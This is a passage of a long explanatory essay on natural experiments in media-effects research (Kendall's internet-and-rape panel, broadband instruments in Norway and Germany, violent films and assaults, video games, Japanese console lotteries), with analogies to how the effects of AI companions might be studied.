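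The data were also too few to reliably detect an effect of the average size. With a standard error of 0.254, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 0.254 = 0.71, or about 7% less rape for 10 points more access. If the true coefficient were −0.31, the main regression would produce a significant estimate less than a quarter of the time. Any significant negative estimate would be at least 0.50 in size, overstating the true effect by 60% or more.

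Kendall suggested in the 2006 version of his paper that easier access to pornography might reduce sexual violence against women, but in the 2007 version he suggested only that easier access might not increase it.

### From regions to individuals

Even a perfectly measured relationship between states would leave room for the ecological fallacy, because the fall in rape might have happened entirely among men without the internet. Robinson gave the classic demonstration in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), using the 1930 US census.

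Among people aged 10 and over, 9.9% of those born abroad were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of those born in the United States. For individuals, the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was positive, at +0.118. But when Robinson correlated the percentage of immigrants in each state with the percentage of illiterate people, he got −0.526. With the country divided into nine regions instead of 48 states, the correlation was −0.619. States with a higher percentage of immigrants tended to have less illiteracy, which can happen if immigrants settle mainly where the rest of the population reads well.

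The same reversal could occur with AI companions. Two hypothetical regions differ both in how many people use companions and in how lonely people generally are.

| | Share using a companion | Lonely among users | Lonely among others | Lonely overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 20% | 40% | 30% | 32% |
| Region B | 60% | 25% | 15% | 21% |

The overall loneliness rate is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 30 = 32% in Region A and 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 15 = 21% in Region B. Region B has more users and less loneliness, yet in both regions users are lonelier than other people. Region B might have more young people, who use companions more and, in this example, are less lonely.

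Someone with only regional totals would see just the first and last columns. Robinson explained that such totals do not determine the numbers in between. In Region A, 20% of people use a companion and 32% are lonely, but those figures would be the same whether none of the users were lonely or all of them were.

Researchers can fill in the missing columns only by making assumptions. According to *An evaluation of the performance and suitability of R × C methods*, the statistician Leo Goodman identified conditions for avoiding the fallacy a few years after Robinson. In the simplest version, the loneliness rate among users is the same in every region, and so is the rate among non-users. Applied to the two regions above, this assumption gives a loneliness rate of 10% for users and 37.5% for non-users. In fact, the rate is 10 points higher for users than for non-users. The method fails because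 loneliness among non-users is 30% in the region with fewer users and 15% in the region with more.

Following regions over time, as Kendall did, controls for permanent differences between them but doesn't show which people changed. If companion use rose in Region B and loneliness fell, the people who became less lonely might still be the non-users. Data on individuals would show who is lonely, but not whether companions are the cause, because people who choose to use companions may already differ from those who don't.

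Robinson concluded that group correlations can never substitute for individual ones. Some epidemiologists think researchers have taken this too far. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* criticises the belief that associations between individuals are always closer to the causal truth. A regional comparison can be better if the policy applies to a whole region, because regional totals also include any effect on users' friends.

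### When the internet changes what people report

Kendall counts only rapes reported to the police, and he cites survey data in which 58% were not. If the share reported were unrelated to internet access, the missing cases would make his estimate less precise but would not bias it. He thought any bias probably worked against his finding, because the internet might help victims document threats and might also lead to more face-to-face meetings, and so more opportunities for rape.

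Falstaff drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Victims report rape by an acquaintance less often than rape by a stranger, so if online dating shifted some offences from strangers to acquaintances, reported rape could fall without any fall in the true number. To illustrate with invented reporting rates, suppose victims report 60% of rapes by strangers and 30% of rapes by acquaintances. If each group commits 50 of 100 rapes, the police record 30 + 15 = 45. If strangers commit 40 and acquaintances 60, the police record 24 + 18 = 42, a drop of 6.7%, which is close to Kendall's headline effect. Falstaff offered the shift only as a possibility, but Kendall's state data contain nothing about the relationship between victim and offender that could rule it out.

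Official records could mislead researchers about AI companions in a similar way. If people start telling a chatbot about their depression instead of a doctor, diagnoses will fall in regions with many users even if nobody feels better. Researchers can avoid that particular error by asking everyone the same questions in a survey.

### Before and after legalisation

Earlier researchers had studied changes in the law, most famously in Denmark, which legalised pornography in the 1960s. As Kendall recounts, the criminologist Berl Kutchinsky found in 1973 that rape did not increase afterwards and that some other sex offences became less common. Legalisation was more abrupt than the spread of the internet, and it did not depend on how many households could afford a computer.

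But Denmark changed its law for the whole country at once, so Kutchinsky's before-and-after comparison could not separate the effect of legalisation from anything else that changed in those years, a weakness Giglio pointed out in 1985. Studies that compared places reached a different conclusion. Court found in 1976 that countries where pornography was more available had more rape, and two American studies in the 1980s found more rape in states where sex magazines sold well. Those studies mostly compared places at a single time, so they could not account for permanent differences between them.

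The weakest version of the argument uses national trends alone. D'Amato (2006), in *Rape, Porn and Criminality*, noted that rape in the United States had declined sharply since the 1970s while pornography became easier to get, and suggested that pornography might have helped. A commenter on Falstaff's post replied that pornography had also spread rapidly in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when the rape rate rose.

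### What a panel of regions can measure

Kendall's panel improves on these studies because it follows many places at once and removes fixed differences between places and changes common to all of them. His data suggest that, after adjusting for the measured controls, reported rape fell more where home internet spread faster, though by an uncertain amount. They cannot show that pornography was the reason, because home internet also brought games, chatrooms, dating sites and email. According to figures Kendall cites, one in four internet users admitted visiting an adult site in October 2003, for an average of 74 minutes.

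A state panel of chatbot use would have the same problem. Far more Americans use chatbots for any purpose than for companionship, so differences between states would mostly reflect use for work, study and search. Kendall also cautions that his design captures effects within the same year, which would be too soon to see any effect on marriage.

Better measurement would not explain why some states adopted the internet faster than others. Over five years, the share of households with internet access rose from 24% to 65% in North Dakota but only from 28% to 47% in New Mexico, and the causes of that difference may also have affected crime. Landsburg's 50 experiments were therefore not natural experiments in the strict sense. Kendall tried several instrumental variables, including state sales taxes and subscriptions to pornographic magazines, but they predicted internet access too weakly to be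 useful. Economists later used the construction of broadband networks as a stronger source of variation. Their estimates for Norway suggested that broadband increased reported sex crime, but a German study found no such increase in rape.

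## Broadband construction as a natural experiment

Kendall's comparison of states depended on how quickly residents chose to take up the internet. Broadband let economists reduce the influence of that choice, because households could subscribe only once a fast connection was available. Some households got access earlier than others, often because of the order in which engineers extended the network or the length of the copper wire between the house and its telephone exchange.

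### From a cable to an estimate

In Norway, a public programme with limited funds built broadband access points between 2000 and 2008, so some municipalities waited years longer than others. *Broadband Internet* (Bhuller, Havnes and colleagues, 2013) used these delays to estimate how internet use affects sex crime. In a design like this, researchers compare the change in reported crime in newly covered municipalities with the change in those still waiting, then divide the difference by the extra internet use that coverage brought (the first stage).

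Germany offers a different instrument, the distance from a village to its telephone exchange. Most early broadband there used DSL, which sends data over ordinary telephone wires. Engineers laid out the West German telephone network in the 1960s for voice calls, which sound the same however long the wire is. A DSL signal weakens with distance, and beyond 4,200 metres from the exchange it did not work without expensive new cable. A village 4,000 metres away could therefore get broadband while a neighbouring village at 4,500 metres might not, because of where engineers had put the exchange 40 years earlier.

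Falck, Gold and Heblich first used this limit to study voting, and *The Internet Effects on Sex Crime and Murder* (Nolte, 2017) applied it to crime. In Nolte's data, about 86% of households in municipalities within the limit could get DSL. The share fell gradually over the next two kilometres, so DSL was almost as available just outside the limit as just inside it.

### What would invalidate the instrument

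A construction schedule is a valid instrument only if the places connected early would otherwise have followed the same path as those connected late. Builders may prefer growing or prosperous towns, where crime and loneliness might be changing anyway. In the forum thread *Does internet use trigger sex crime?* (started by wilful, 2011), one commenter pointed out that the Norwegian researchers themselves had called the selection criteria "somewhat unclear".

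Distance has a similar weakness, since exchanges tend to be where many people live and villages with long wires are usually remote. Nolte reduced the problem by comparing only municipalities that had no exchange of their own and shared the same one. He also looked at changes in crime between 1996–99, before DSL, and 2005–08, which removes the effect of permanent differences between villages.

People's choices can also undermine distance as an instrument. Families who want fast internet can move closer to the exchange, and towns can pay for new cable. Nolte found 151 distant municipalities with much more broadband than their distance predicted, possibly because of special investment programmes, and excluded them from his main analysis. This resembles dropping trial participants who ignored their assignment. His estimates were somewhat weaker when he included these municipalities.

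Finally, the cable must affect the outcome only through the exposure being studied. Economists have used the same Norwegian construction programme to study workers' productivity, the matching of workers to jobs, foreign trade and investment in shares. If broadband changes who has a job, it may change crime or friendships among people who never go online at home. An estimate of the effect of internet use would wrongly include those changes.

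### More reported sex crime in Norway

Bhuller and colleagues found that internet use substantially increased reports of rape and other sex crimes, as well as charges and convictions. In an earlier working paper, Bhuller, Havnes and colleagues (2011) estimated that each additional percentage point of internet use led to 0.14 more reported rapes per 100,000 inhabitants. The estimate for child sexual abuse was similar, at 0.16, but less certain.

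The researchers considered three mechanisms. The internet might lead more victims to report crimes. It might help offenders meet victims, for example through chat rooms. Or it might make some people more likely to commit sex crimes, possibly because they watch more pornography.

The researchers tested the reporting explanation by looking at what happened after a report. They expected that victims with strong evidence would have gone to the police anyway, so any additional reports encouraged by the internet should lead to charges less often. The ratio of charges to reports did not fall, and the time between a crime and its report did not change. A commenter in the thread started by wilful objected that many victims with strong cases also stay silent. If the internet encouraged those victims to come forward, reports, charges and convictions could all rise without more crimes taking place.

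The evidence on matching is weaker. Other types of crime did not change, which makes a change in how people spent their evenings a less likely explanation. But dating sites and chat rooms could increase sex crime without affecting burglary, so this result does not rule out matching.

The best evidence for the third mechanism comes from Norwegian municipalities near the Swedish border. Norway banned the distribution of pornography, but Swedish shops sold it legally, so people in these municipalities already had access to it. Internet use had a weaker effect on sex crime there, as we would expect if pornography was responsible. However, border municipalities may differ from others in many ways, and the researchers acknowledged that they could not rule out matching or reporting.

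### Checking the implied total

A simple way to test an estimate like this is to multiply it by the whole change in exposure and compare the result with the number of cases that actually occurred. The check on the Norwegian estimate comes from a post on Good Authority, a political science site, written in reply to a reader named Ryan King who had sent in the paper. Internet use in Norway had grown by roughly 50 percentage points, so the implied increase in reported rape is

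50 × 0.14 = 7 per 100,000.

The total rate was about 15, so the internet would have caused nearly half of all reported rapes. It would likewise have caused 8 of about 25 cases of child sexual abuse, or about a third.

The working paper's own total is much smaller. In a sentence quoted in the forum thread, the researchers estimated that about one in eleven rapes in 2006 would not have happened without broadband. If the rate that year was about 11 per 100,000, this means about one case per 100,000. At 0.14 cases per percentage point of internet use, that corresponds to about 7 points. The two totals would be consistent if only about 7% of Norwegians were online because of broadband, and the rest of the growth in internet use would have happened anyway through slower connections.

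The smaller total is easier to defend because it covers only the kind of people whose behavior the instrument changed. Applying 0.14 to all 50 points assumes that people eager enough to go online over a telephone modem responded as much as people who waited for broadband. Even the smaller total is uncertain, because an estimate of 0.14 that was only just significant at the 5% level would be compatible with true effects from almost zero to 0.28.

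### Less reported child abuse in Germany

Nolte reached a different conclusion. In his main results, an extra percentage point of DSL availability reduced reported child sexual abuse by 0.059 cases per 10,000 inhabitants, with a standard error of 0.029. He found no significant effect on rape, homicide or sex crime as a whole. The final version, *The internet effects on sex crime offenses* (2019), published under his new surname, Diegmann, reports a reduction in sex crime and suggests that consumption of "extreme media" helps to explain it.

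The German estimate fails the implied-total check by more than the Norwegian one. DSL was available to about 84% of households, so the total effect would be

84 × 0.059 = 5.0 cases per 10,000,

when police recorded only about one case per 10,000 both before and after broadband arrived. Taken literally, the estimate implies that child abuse would have risen to six times its earlier level if Germany had never built DSL. The smallest estimate among Nolte's alternative specifications, 0.023, still implies about two cases prevented for each one recorded.

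Such large totals can arise when researchers divide by a small first stage. Among the municipalities with data on child abuse, DSL coverage was only 4.8 percentage points lower beyond the limit than within it. At 0.059 cases per 10,000 people for each point, the raw difference between the two groups was 4.8 × 0.059 = 0.28 cases per 10,000, or one additional case every 35 years in a village of 1,000 people. Scaling up to complete coverage multiplies any difference between near and distant villages that is unrelated to DSL by more than 20.

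Nolte checked for such differences by comparing how crime had changed between 1996 and 1999, before either group had DSL. Child abuse had grown by 0.14 more cases per 10,000 in the distant villages, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the standard error was 0.29, about as large as the 0.28 he later attributed to broadband, so the check would usually have missed an existing trend large enough to produce the whole result.

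### Why the two studies disagree

Nolte's findings on rape may be consistent with the Norwegian estimates. Converting Nolte's figures to cases per 100,000 allows a comparison.

| | Norway | Germany | 95% interval, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (one percentage point) | Internet use | DSL availability | |
| Rape | +0.14 | +0.07 | −0.77 to +0.91 |
| Child sexual abuse | +0.16 | −0.59 | −1.16 to −0.02 |

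The German interval for rape easily includes the Norwegian estimate. Only 505 municipalities had data on rape, and the distance limit changed their DSL availability by 3.5 points. The minimum detectable effect was 2.8 × 0.43 = 1.2 cases per 100,000 for each point, almost nine times the effect found in Norway. Nolte's study had almost no chance of detecting an effect as small as Norway's, so the "no effect on rape" in its abstract is little evidence against the Norwegian result.

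The results for child abuse are further apart. The gap is 0.75 cases per 100,000, which is about 2.6 times the standard error of the German estimate, though this ratio is somewhat smaller when the uncertainty in the Norwegian estimate is included. Chance could still have contributed, because Nolte tested four categories of crime. If broadband affected none of them and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁴ = 19%.

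Nolte suggests that the two instruments may have had different compliers. His were small places far from an exchange. The Norwegian compliers were municipalities where more people went online because coverage had grown in the previous year, and over time the mix of these municipalities became more rural too. If the type of place explains the disagreement, the Norwegian effect should have weakened in the later years of construction. Researchers could test this by splitting the period.

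He also suggests that Germans already had pornography on videotape, so broadband changed the format more than the amount. This fits the weaker effect near the Swedish border and could explain why rape did not rise in Germany, but it cannot explain why child abuse would fall. For that, Nolte points to illegal pornography. In the one state with detailed records, over 90% of it involved children. Police recorded more illegal pornography offences where broadband was more available, at least in 2007 and 2008, and he infers that some potential offenders turned to this material instead of abusing a child. The figures count only the cases police discovered, so they may also reflect where police were looking.

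Differences in reporting are hard to judge because the two studies make nearly opposite assumptions. Both expect that if the internet makes reporting easier, it will bring in weaker cases. Bhuller and colleagues expected police to bring charges in fewer of them, while Nolte expected police to solve more of them. Neither found a significant change. Nolte's estimate for child abuse became more negative (−0.086 per 10,000) when he left out Lower Saxony, where victims could report crimes online. Reporting may therefore have hidden part of a decline, although the estimates with and without Lower Saxony did not differ significantly.

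Some offences may also have moved from one village to the next. In an earlier draft, *Sex Crime, Murder, and Broadband Internet Expansion*, Nolte (2016) found that broadband in one municipality increased sex crime in neighbouring ones, mainly rape and child abuse. His abstract from the following year does not mention this result. The spillover matters because his design compares villages that share an exchange, which are often neighbours. If broadband in one village leads a resident to offend in the next instead, crime falls in the first relative to the second even though the total has not changed. This interference would make broadband look protective.

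Neither study therefore gives a reliable estimate of the internet's effect on sex crime. The Norwegian result is more plausible in size and consistent across reports, charges and convictions, but it depends on a construction schedule whose criteria are unclear. The German study has a better explanation for why some places got broadband and others did not, but its instrument changed access too little to measure the effect on rare crimes in small villages.

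### Friends, clubs and evenings out

Social life is closer than crime to what AI companions might change, and it is easier to measure because everyone in a survey can say how often they see friends. In *Surfing Alone?*, Bauernschuster, Falck and Woessmann studied social life using an expensive mistake in East Germany. After reunification, the state telephone company connected 11% of East German households with an advanced fibre system called OPAL. OPAL turned out to be incompatible with DSL, so the areas that had the most modern telephone lines in the 1990s could not get broadband in the 2000s.

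The economists, whose research Deutsche Telekom partly funded, followed about 3,000 East Germans from 2001 to 2008. They used people's 2001 addresses and the original network to determine who lived in an OPAL area, so later moves and repairs could not affect the comparison. Their main outcome was an index of cultural outings, time with friends and relatives, volunteering and political engagement.

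People in OPAL areas were 8 percentage points less likely to have broadband at home, and their index fell by 0.113 SD relative to that of people elsewhere. Dividing that fall by the difference in access gives an estimate that home broadband raises the index by about 1.3 SD (1.4 using the rounded figures here). The estimate is significant only at the 10% level.

An increase of 1.3 SD would take an average person to about the 90th percentile of sociability. In 2008, 44% of East Germans had broadband at home, so if everyone with broadband responded like the compliers, the average for the whole region would have risen by 0.44 × 1.3 = 0.57 SD. An effect that large is hard to believe. When the economists compared people across Germany who did and did not get broadband, without using the instrument, the gain in the index was only about 0.05 SD.

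The larger estimate could be too high because the groups started at different levels. In 2001, before broadband, people in OPAL areas scored higher on all but one of the separate measures, and significantly higher on interest in politics. Interest in politics was also the only separate measure on which broadband later had a significant effect. If the OPAL group's 2001 scores were unusually high by chance, they would probably have fallen by 2008 regardless of broadband.

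The study's 95% interval excludes a fall in the index of more than 0.16 SD, so broadband probably did not severely damage social life among the people whose access the construction changed. A smaller loss remains possible. In the comparison without the instrument, only socialising with friends and relatives, the measure most relevant to AI companions, had a negative estimate, and it was not statistically significant. A small sample of children aged 7 to 16 also showed no sign that broadband displaced their social activities.

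British data suggest that broadband reduced some social and civic activities. Geraci, Nardotto, Reggiani and Sabatini combined a long-running household survey with the distance from each home to its telephone exchange, in a network designed in the 1930s. *Did the Internet Displace Social Capital?*, their summary for the Institute for Family Studies, reports that once broadband reached an area, people who lived closer to the exchange, and so had faster connections, went less often to the cinema, concerts and the theatre. They also became less involved in civic and political life, but their meetings with friends did not detectably decline. The summary gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear whether the declines were large enough to matter.

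The German and British findings differ most on evenings out. In the German comparison without the instrument, people who got broadband went to the cinema and concerts more often, perhaps because it was easier to find events and book tickets. In Britain, entertainment at home seems to have mattered more. Results for political participation vary even within Germany. Falck, Gold and Heblich found that the internet reduced voter turnout in the west, while Bauernschuster and colleagues found no fall in the east. Their estimates from official election data rule out a fall of more than 0.19 percentage points for every 10-point increase in broadband availability.

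Neither study detected a fall in time with friends. This is the most relevant finding for forecasting the effects of AI companions, but it offers limited reassurance. A medium that mostly provides films, websites and a faster way to write to people one knows, as broadband did in those years, can replace the cinema without replacing friends. An AI companion offers conversation, which many people also want from a friend, so it might reduce time with friends and leave cinema-going unchanged.

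### One cable, many uses

All of these studies estimate the effect of everything that arrived through the cable. In a 2007 survey of German internet users cited by Bauernschuster and colleagues, 95% searched for information, 89% used email, 55% ordered products and 49% looked for entertainment. The total effect of broadband is

the sum, over all uses, of (change in that use × effect of that use).

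A single instrument estimates only the total effect, which many combinations of separate effects could produce. The two hypothetical combinations below both produce the Norwegian figure of 0.14.

| Contribution to reported rapes per 100,000, for each point of internet use | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Pornography | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| Meeting people online | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| More evenings at home | −0.10 | −0.04 |
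| More reporting by victims | 0 | +0.10 |
| Total | +0.14 | +0.14 |

Pornography causes rape in version A and prevents it in version B. Studying ten times as many municipalities would give a more precise estimate of the total effect but would not help distinguish the two versions. Kendall's opposite result for the United States might reflect a different mix of uses, even if both estimates were correct.

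Births and marriages raise the same difficulty. N-IUSSP's *Does broadband Internet affect fertility in Germany?* draws on research into home offices and married women's employment, and into broadband and teenage births. A fast connection could increase births by letting parents work from home, or reduce them by giving teenagers something else to do in the evening. It could also increase marriages through dating sites or reduce them through solitary entertainment, so a change in births or marriages would not show how online relationships had affected people.

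This mistake is easy to make when studying AI companions. Suppose a telephone company gives some regions free access to a general chatbot. Chatbot use rises by 20 percentage points, companionship use rises by 2 points, and average loneliness falls by 0.01 SD. Dividing by all new use gives a fall of 0.01 ÷ 0.20 = 0.05 SD per new user. Dividing by new companionship use gives 0.01 ÷ 0.02 = 0.5 SD, which would make companionship look like a very effective treatment for loneliness. The free offer is a valid instrument for chatbot use as a whole, but it is not valid for companionship, because the second calculation assumes that the chatbot's help with job applications, homework and medical questions had no effect on loneliness.

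For some decisions, the total effect of broadband is the right quantity to estimate. A government deciding whether to pay for rural broadband needs to know the combined effect of everything people will do with it, including the harmful parts. But a decision about banning AI companions depends on the effect of one use, which broadband studies cannot estimate even for the uses that existed at the time. What people do over the same connection also changes with time. Few Germans had a smartphone in 2008, so an estimate from those years measures the effect of an internet that people mostly used at a desk.

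Researchers can sometimes narrow down which use of broadband caused an effect. The Swedish border helped because it changed how much one use mattered while leaving the others unchanged. An equivalent for AI companions would be a chatbot that launches everywhere on the same day but with its romantic or role-playing features switched off in some places for legal reasons. Detailed records of what people do online help less than they seem to, because people choose their own uses. To separate the effects of two uses, researchers need a source of variation for each. Film and video game releases come closer to providing one, since each makes a single product available and leaves the rest of the internet unchanged.

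## Release dates and lotteries as natural experiments for films and games

A big film opens nationwide on one Friday and loses most of its audience within two or three weeks, so the number of people watching violent films rises and falls sharply from one weekend to the next. Dahl and DellaVigna (2009) used these swings in *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* to estimate the effect of violent films on assaults in the United States.

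### Cinema audiences and assaults

Dahl and DellaVigna calculated daily film audiences from 1995 to 2004 by dividing box-office takings by the average ticket price. They took violence ratings from Kids-in-Mind, a website whose trained volunteers score each film from 0 to 10. Films that scored 8 or more, such as *Hannibal*, counted as strongly violent, and those that scored 5 to 7, such as *Spider-Man*, as mildly violent. The weekend audience for strongly violent films ranged from almost nobody to 12 million people. The crime data came from police reports that give the hour of each assault and cover 2.3 million assaults over 1,563 weekend days, but leave out the largest cities.

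Studios choose release dates, so simply comparing weekends is misleading. When Dahl and DellaVigna adjusted only for the year, an extra million viewers of strongly violent films was associated with 3.2% more assaults. Nonviolent films were also associated with more assaults, because studios save big films for summer and holidays, when assaults are more common. When they also adjusted for the day of the week, the date and holidays, the estimate for strongly violent films changed to 0.7% fewer assaults.

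Weather could still bias Dahl and DellaVigna's estimates, since a wet Saturday fills cinemas and empties the streets. They therefore used each film's audience the *following* weekend as an instrument to predict its audience this weekend. If films of a certain kind usually lose half their audience in a week, one that sells 4 million tickets next weekend should have sold about 8 million this weekend, whatever the weather. The predictions were accurate, with each extra million predicted viewers of strongly violent films matching about 0.91 million actual ones. They estimated that a million more of these viewers reduced assaults that day by 1.06%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 1.7%. The instrument removes bias from one-day shocks but not from a heatwave that lasts both weekends.

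### In the cinema and away from the bar

The hour of each assault helps to explain the fall. The table gives the estimated change in assaults for each million viewers.

| Time of day | Strongly violent films | Mildly violent films | Nonviolent films |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 a.m. to noon | −0.5% | −1.1% | −0.3% |
| Noon to 6 p.m. | −0.3% | 0.0% | +0.2% |
| 6 p.m. to midnight | −1.3% | −1.1% | −0.6% |
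| Midnight to 6 a.m. | −1.9% | −2.1% | −0.6% |

Only the four estimates for violent films after 6 p.m. are significant at the 5% level. The morning figure for mildly violent films is hard to attribute to that day's films, because few people have been to the cinema by then. Dahl and DellaVigna attribute it to the previous day's films, and the estimate for the whole daytime is smaller, at −0.3%.

They call the evening effect voluntary incapacitation, because people can't commit assault while they are watching a film. A million viewers are 1/300 of the population, and a cinema trip takes up about half the evening. If the audience were no more violent than anyone else, assaults would fall by 0.5 × 1/300, or 0.17%. The actual fall of 1.3% is nearly eight times as large, so people who might commit assault must be heavily overrepresented in the audience. Spending diaries support this only in part.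 Households headed by someone under 30 were 2.2 times overrepresented at strongly violent films, and single men of that age 2.9 times, though with a large margin of error. The rest of the fall would have to come from more violent people within those groups choosing these films, or from potential victims also being in the cinema.

Dahl and DellaVigna attribute the fall in assaults after midnight mainly to filmgoers drinking less that night. Incapacitation cannot explain it, because most of the audience has left by then. In the early hours, a million viewers of strongly violent films reduced assaults involving alcohol or drugs by 2.9% and other assaults by 1.6%. Assaults by people aged 21 to 24, who could drink legally, fell by 3.8%, compared with 0.6% for those aged 17 to 20.

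These contrasts fit the explanation but do not prove it. If the two age groups' estimates are independent, the gap of 3.2 percentage points between them has a standard error of about 1.9 and is not statistically significant. Spending diaries showed only weak signs that people drank less away from home. Assaults also fell when people rented violent films on video or DVD, even though they could drink while watching at home, so having a quieter evening may matter as much as staying sober.

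Dahl and DellaVigna calculated that violent films prevented almost 1,000 assaults on an average weekend. That total is less certain than the direction of the effect. In their 2007 draft, the evening reduction was only 0.5% to 0.9% per million viewers. The effect may also differ between places. *Advertising, Movies and Crime* analyzed local markets separately and found that violent crime rose with violent films in some, fell in others and did not detectably change in the rest. Chance would produce some of this variation in many small samples, but cities also differ in what else people can do on a Saturday night.

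### Why laboratory experiments point the other way

Psychologists have repeatedly found that people behave more aggressively just after watching violent clips than after watching calm ones. The two kinds of study seem to conflict, but they make different comparisons:

laboratory effect = aggression after a violent film − aggression after a calm film

field effect = aggression after a violent film − aggression after whatever people would otherwise have done

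Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 young men would commit 6 assaults on a night when they watched a violent film, 4 if they watched a comedy and 10 if they went to a bar. An experimenter who assigns them to one of the two films finds that the violent film causes 2 extra assaults. An economist who observes them going to the violent film instead of the bar finds that it prevents 4. Both estimates are correct, but the experimenter fixes the alternative to the violent film, while in the market the men choose it themselves, so the economist's estimate includes the displacement described earlier.

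Dahl and DellaVigna looked for the laboratory effect in their own data. Strongly violent films attract more young men than mildly violent ones, so they should reduce assaults more if the content makes no difference. Using the share of young men among people who rated each film on the Internet Movie Database, they predicted that assaults after midnight would fall by 3.1% for each million viewers. The actual fall was 1.9%. The gap of 1.2 points, a little over a third of the predicted reduction, could be the extra aggression that psychologists find. However, the gap is only marginally significant (p = 0.08), and this interpretation depends on the assumption that potential offenders choose films in the same way as young men who rate films online.

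The studies differ in other ways too. Experimenters typically show students five to ten minutes of extreme violence that they have not chosen to watch, without the arrests and reconciliations that a full film includes. Lindo, Swensen and Waddell (2022), in *Effects of Violent Media Content*, add that the outcomes measured, such as giving someone a blast of white noise, are much milder than assault. They find the laboratory evidence on aggressive tendencies persuasive but think it has probably overstated them. Someone can also become more irritable without hitting anyone. Neuroscience News' *Just a Game?* describes research from City University London in which violent games may have made young children more agitated but did not lead to violence against other people.

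The right comparison for a lawmaker depends on what people would do under the new law. In the example above, a ban on violent films would prevent 2 assaults if the young men watched comedies instead, but cause 4 if they went to the bar. The AI companion trials that compare warm chatbots with cold ones resemble the laboratory study, so they don't show what people would do with their evenings if companions disappeared.

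### Video games

Games are harder to study by release date than films because a sale does not show when someone plays. A cinema ticket dates the exposure to one evening, but someone who buys a game in November may play it until spring. Some buyers would also have been playing another game otherwise, so even a large jump in sales might produce only a small change in total gaming time.

Cunningham, Engelstätter and Ward (2016), in *Violent Video Games and Violent Crime*, compared American crime reports with sales of the 30 best-selling games from 2005 to 2011. According to Lindo and colleagues, they used measures of each game's quality and its time on the market as instruments for sales. The study found no sign that game sales increased crime, and some hint that they reduced it. In an earlier working paper, *Understanding the Effects of Violent Video Games on Violent Crime*, Engelstätter, Cunningham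 and Ward (2011) made the stronger claim that violent games made players more violent but also kept them occupied, and that the second effect was larger. In that version, sales of nonviolent games also reduced crime, which makes time use a more natural explanation than game content.

Other studies mostly agree, but they are not all independent. Jiranaphawiboon's *Does video game violence decrease violent crime?* found fewer assaults by young men in weeks when very violent games sold well, but it used sales of the top 30 games from 2005 to 2014, a period that includes all of Cunningham and colleagues' years. Markey and colleagues (2015) looked at crime around the release dates of violent games, along with sales and online searches for guides to them. Lindo and colleagues describe the result as suggestive evidence of a reduction in crime. In a separate study, Ward found that growth in the number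 of video game shops in each county, a proxy for gaming, was associated with less crime and fewer deaths. This study has the same weakness as Kendall's comparison of states, because shops open where owners expect customers, and those places may be changing in other ways.

None of these studies found that violent games increased crime in the weeks after they went on sale. Their evidence that games reduce crime is much weaker.

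### What a comparison of weeks leaves out

A release date can reveal only effects that come and go with the release. Suppose violent films made their viewers slightly more aggressive permanently, and assaults nationwide rose by half a percent a year as a result. The rise would be the same in weeks with a blockbuster and weeks without one. Dahl and DellaVigna's adjustment for the year, which they needed because more police forces joined the data over time, would remove it.

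Tests for effects up to three weeks after a violent film found none. This rules out a large rebound, in which people only postponed their fights, but not a small lasting change. Three weeks after a strongly violent film, the standard error for evening assaults was 0.44 percentage points, so the minimum detectable effect was 2.8 × 0.44 = 1.2% for each million viewers, about as large as the 1.06% fall on the night itself. An increase of only 0.1% on each later day would cancel that fall within eleven days, and the tests would almost certainly miss it.

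Lindo and colleagues followed crime for longer by studying *The Ultimate Fighter*, a reality show that began on the American cable channel Spike TV in January 2005. Its contestants trained for and fought mixed martial arts bouts, and it turned the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC) from a struggling business into a mainstream sport. People who like watching fights may differ from those who don't, so the economists used each county's ratings for the show's future Monday slot in November 2004, when it mostly carried other programmes, such as a comedy built around a Japanese game show. Some viewers stay with a channel out of habit, and among counties that watched equal amounts of Spike TV overall, each extra percentage point of viewers in the old slot led to 0.52 points more for the new show.

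A 0.1 percentage point increase in first-season viewership reduced violent crime by 0.55% over the next four years (95% interval 0.01% to 1.08%). The drop began in the month of the premiere, came mainly from fewer assaults, and faded after about five years. Before the premiere, crime had followed similar trends in counties with more and fewer viewers in that time slot.

The timing is convincing, but the estimated effect seems too large. In the average county, which had 1.2 million people, 0.1 ratings points meant about 1,200 extra viewers, and the estimate implies 7.5 fewer violent crimes a month. That is 90 fewer a year, or one for every 13 extra viewers of an hour-long weekly programme. Lindo and colleagues reply that the ratings miss most of the exposure, because new fans also watched repeats, rented videos, went to bars to see live fights and drew in their friends. If so, the first stage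 understates the increase in exposure, and the effect per person is much smaller than it appears.

This is the best evidence that violent entertainment need not increase crime even over several years. It cannot show whether viewers' characters changed, because a fan who spends three nights a week at home watching fights could become more aggressive and still commit fewer assaults. Lindo also cautioned, in comments carried by Nordot, that each study's results apply only to people who watched because of the particular circumstances it examined.

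The gap matters more for AI companions than for films. If a new companion app keeps people at home one evening, a survey the next day could detect it. But if years of conversation with an agreeable AI made people less patient with friends, or less practised at meeting strangers, the change would build up too slowly for a study based on release dates to detect.

### Console lotteries in Japan

During the pandemic, shops in Japan could not get enough Nintendo Switch and PlayStation 5 (PS5) consoles, so they held lotteries for the right to buy one. *Causal effect of video gaming on mental well-being in Japan 2020–2022* (Egami, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) compared winners with losers. Its five online surveys collected 97,602 responses from people aged 10 to 69, of which 8,192 came from people who had entered a lottery. Among them, 52% of the 1,773 Switch entrants and 22% of the 6,419 PS5 entrants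 had won. About 35% of entrants were "hardcore" gamers, compared with 14% of those who had not entered.

Winning a lottery for a Switch reduced psychological distress by 0.18 SD (95% interval 0.13 to 0.24), and winning one for a PS5 reduced it by 0.08 SD (0.02 to 0.13). Distress was measured by six questions about the past 30 days. Winning a PS5 also raised life satisfaction by 0.15 SD. Winners spent about half an hour a day more on video games but did not spend more time on smartphone games.

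These are intention-to-treat effects, since some winners never bought a console and some losers found one elsewhere. For owning a console, the estimates are 0.60 SD less distress for the Switch and 0.12 SD less for the PS5, with 0.23 SD more life satisfaction for the PS5. Dividing the effect of winning by the effect of owning gives the approximate first stage:

- for the PS5, 0.15 ÷ 0.23 = 0.65, or 65 percentage points more ownership
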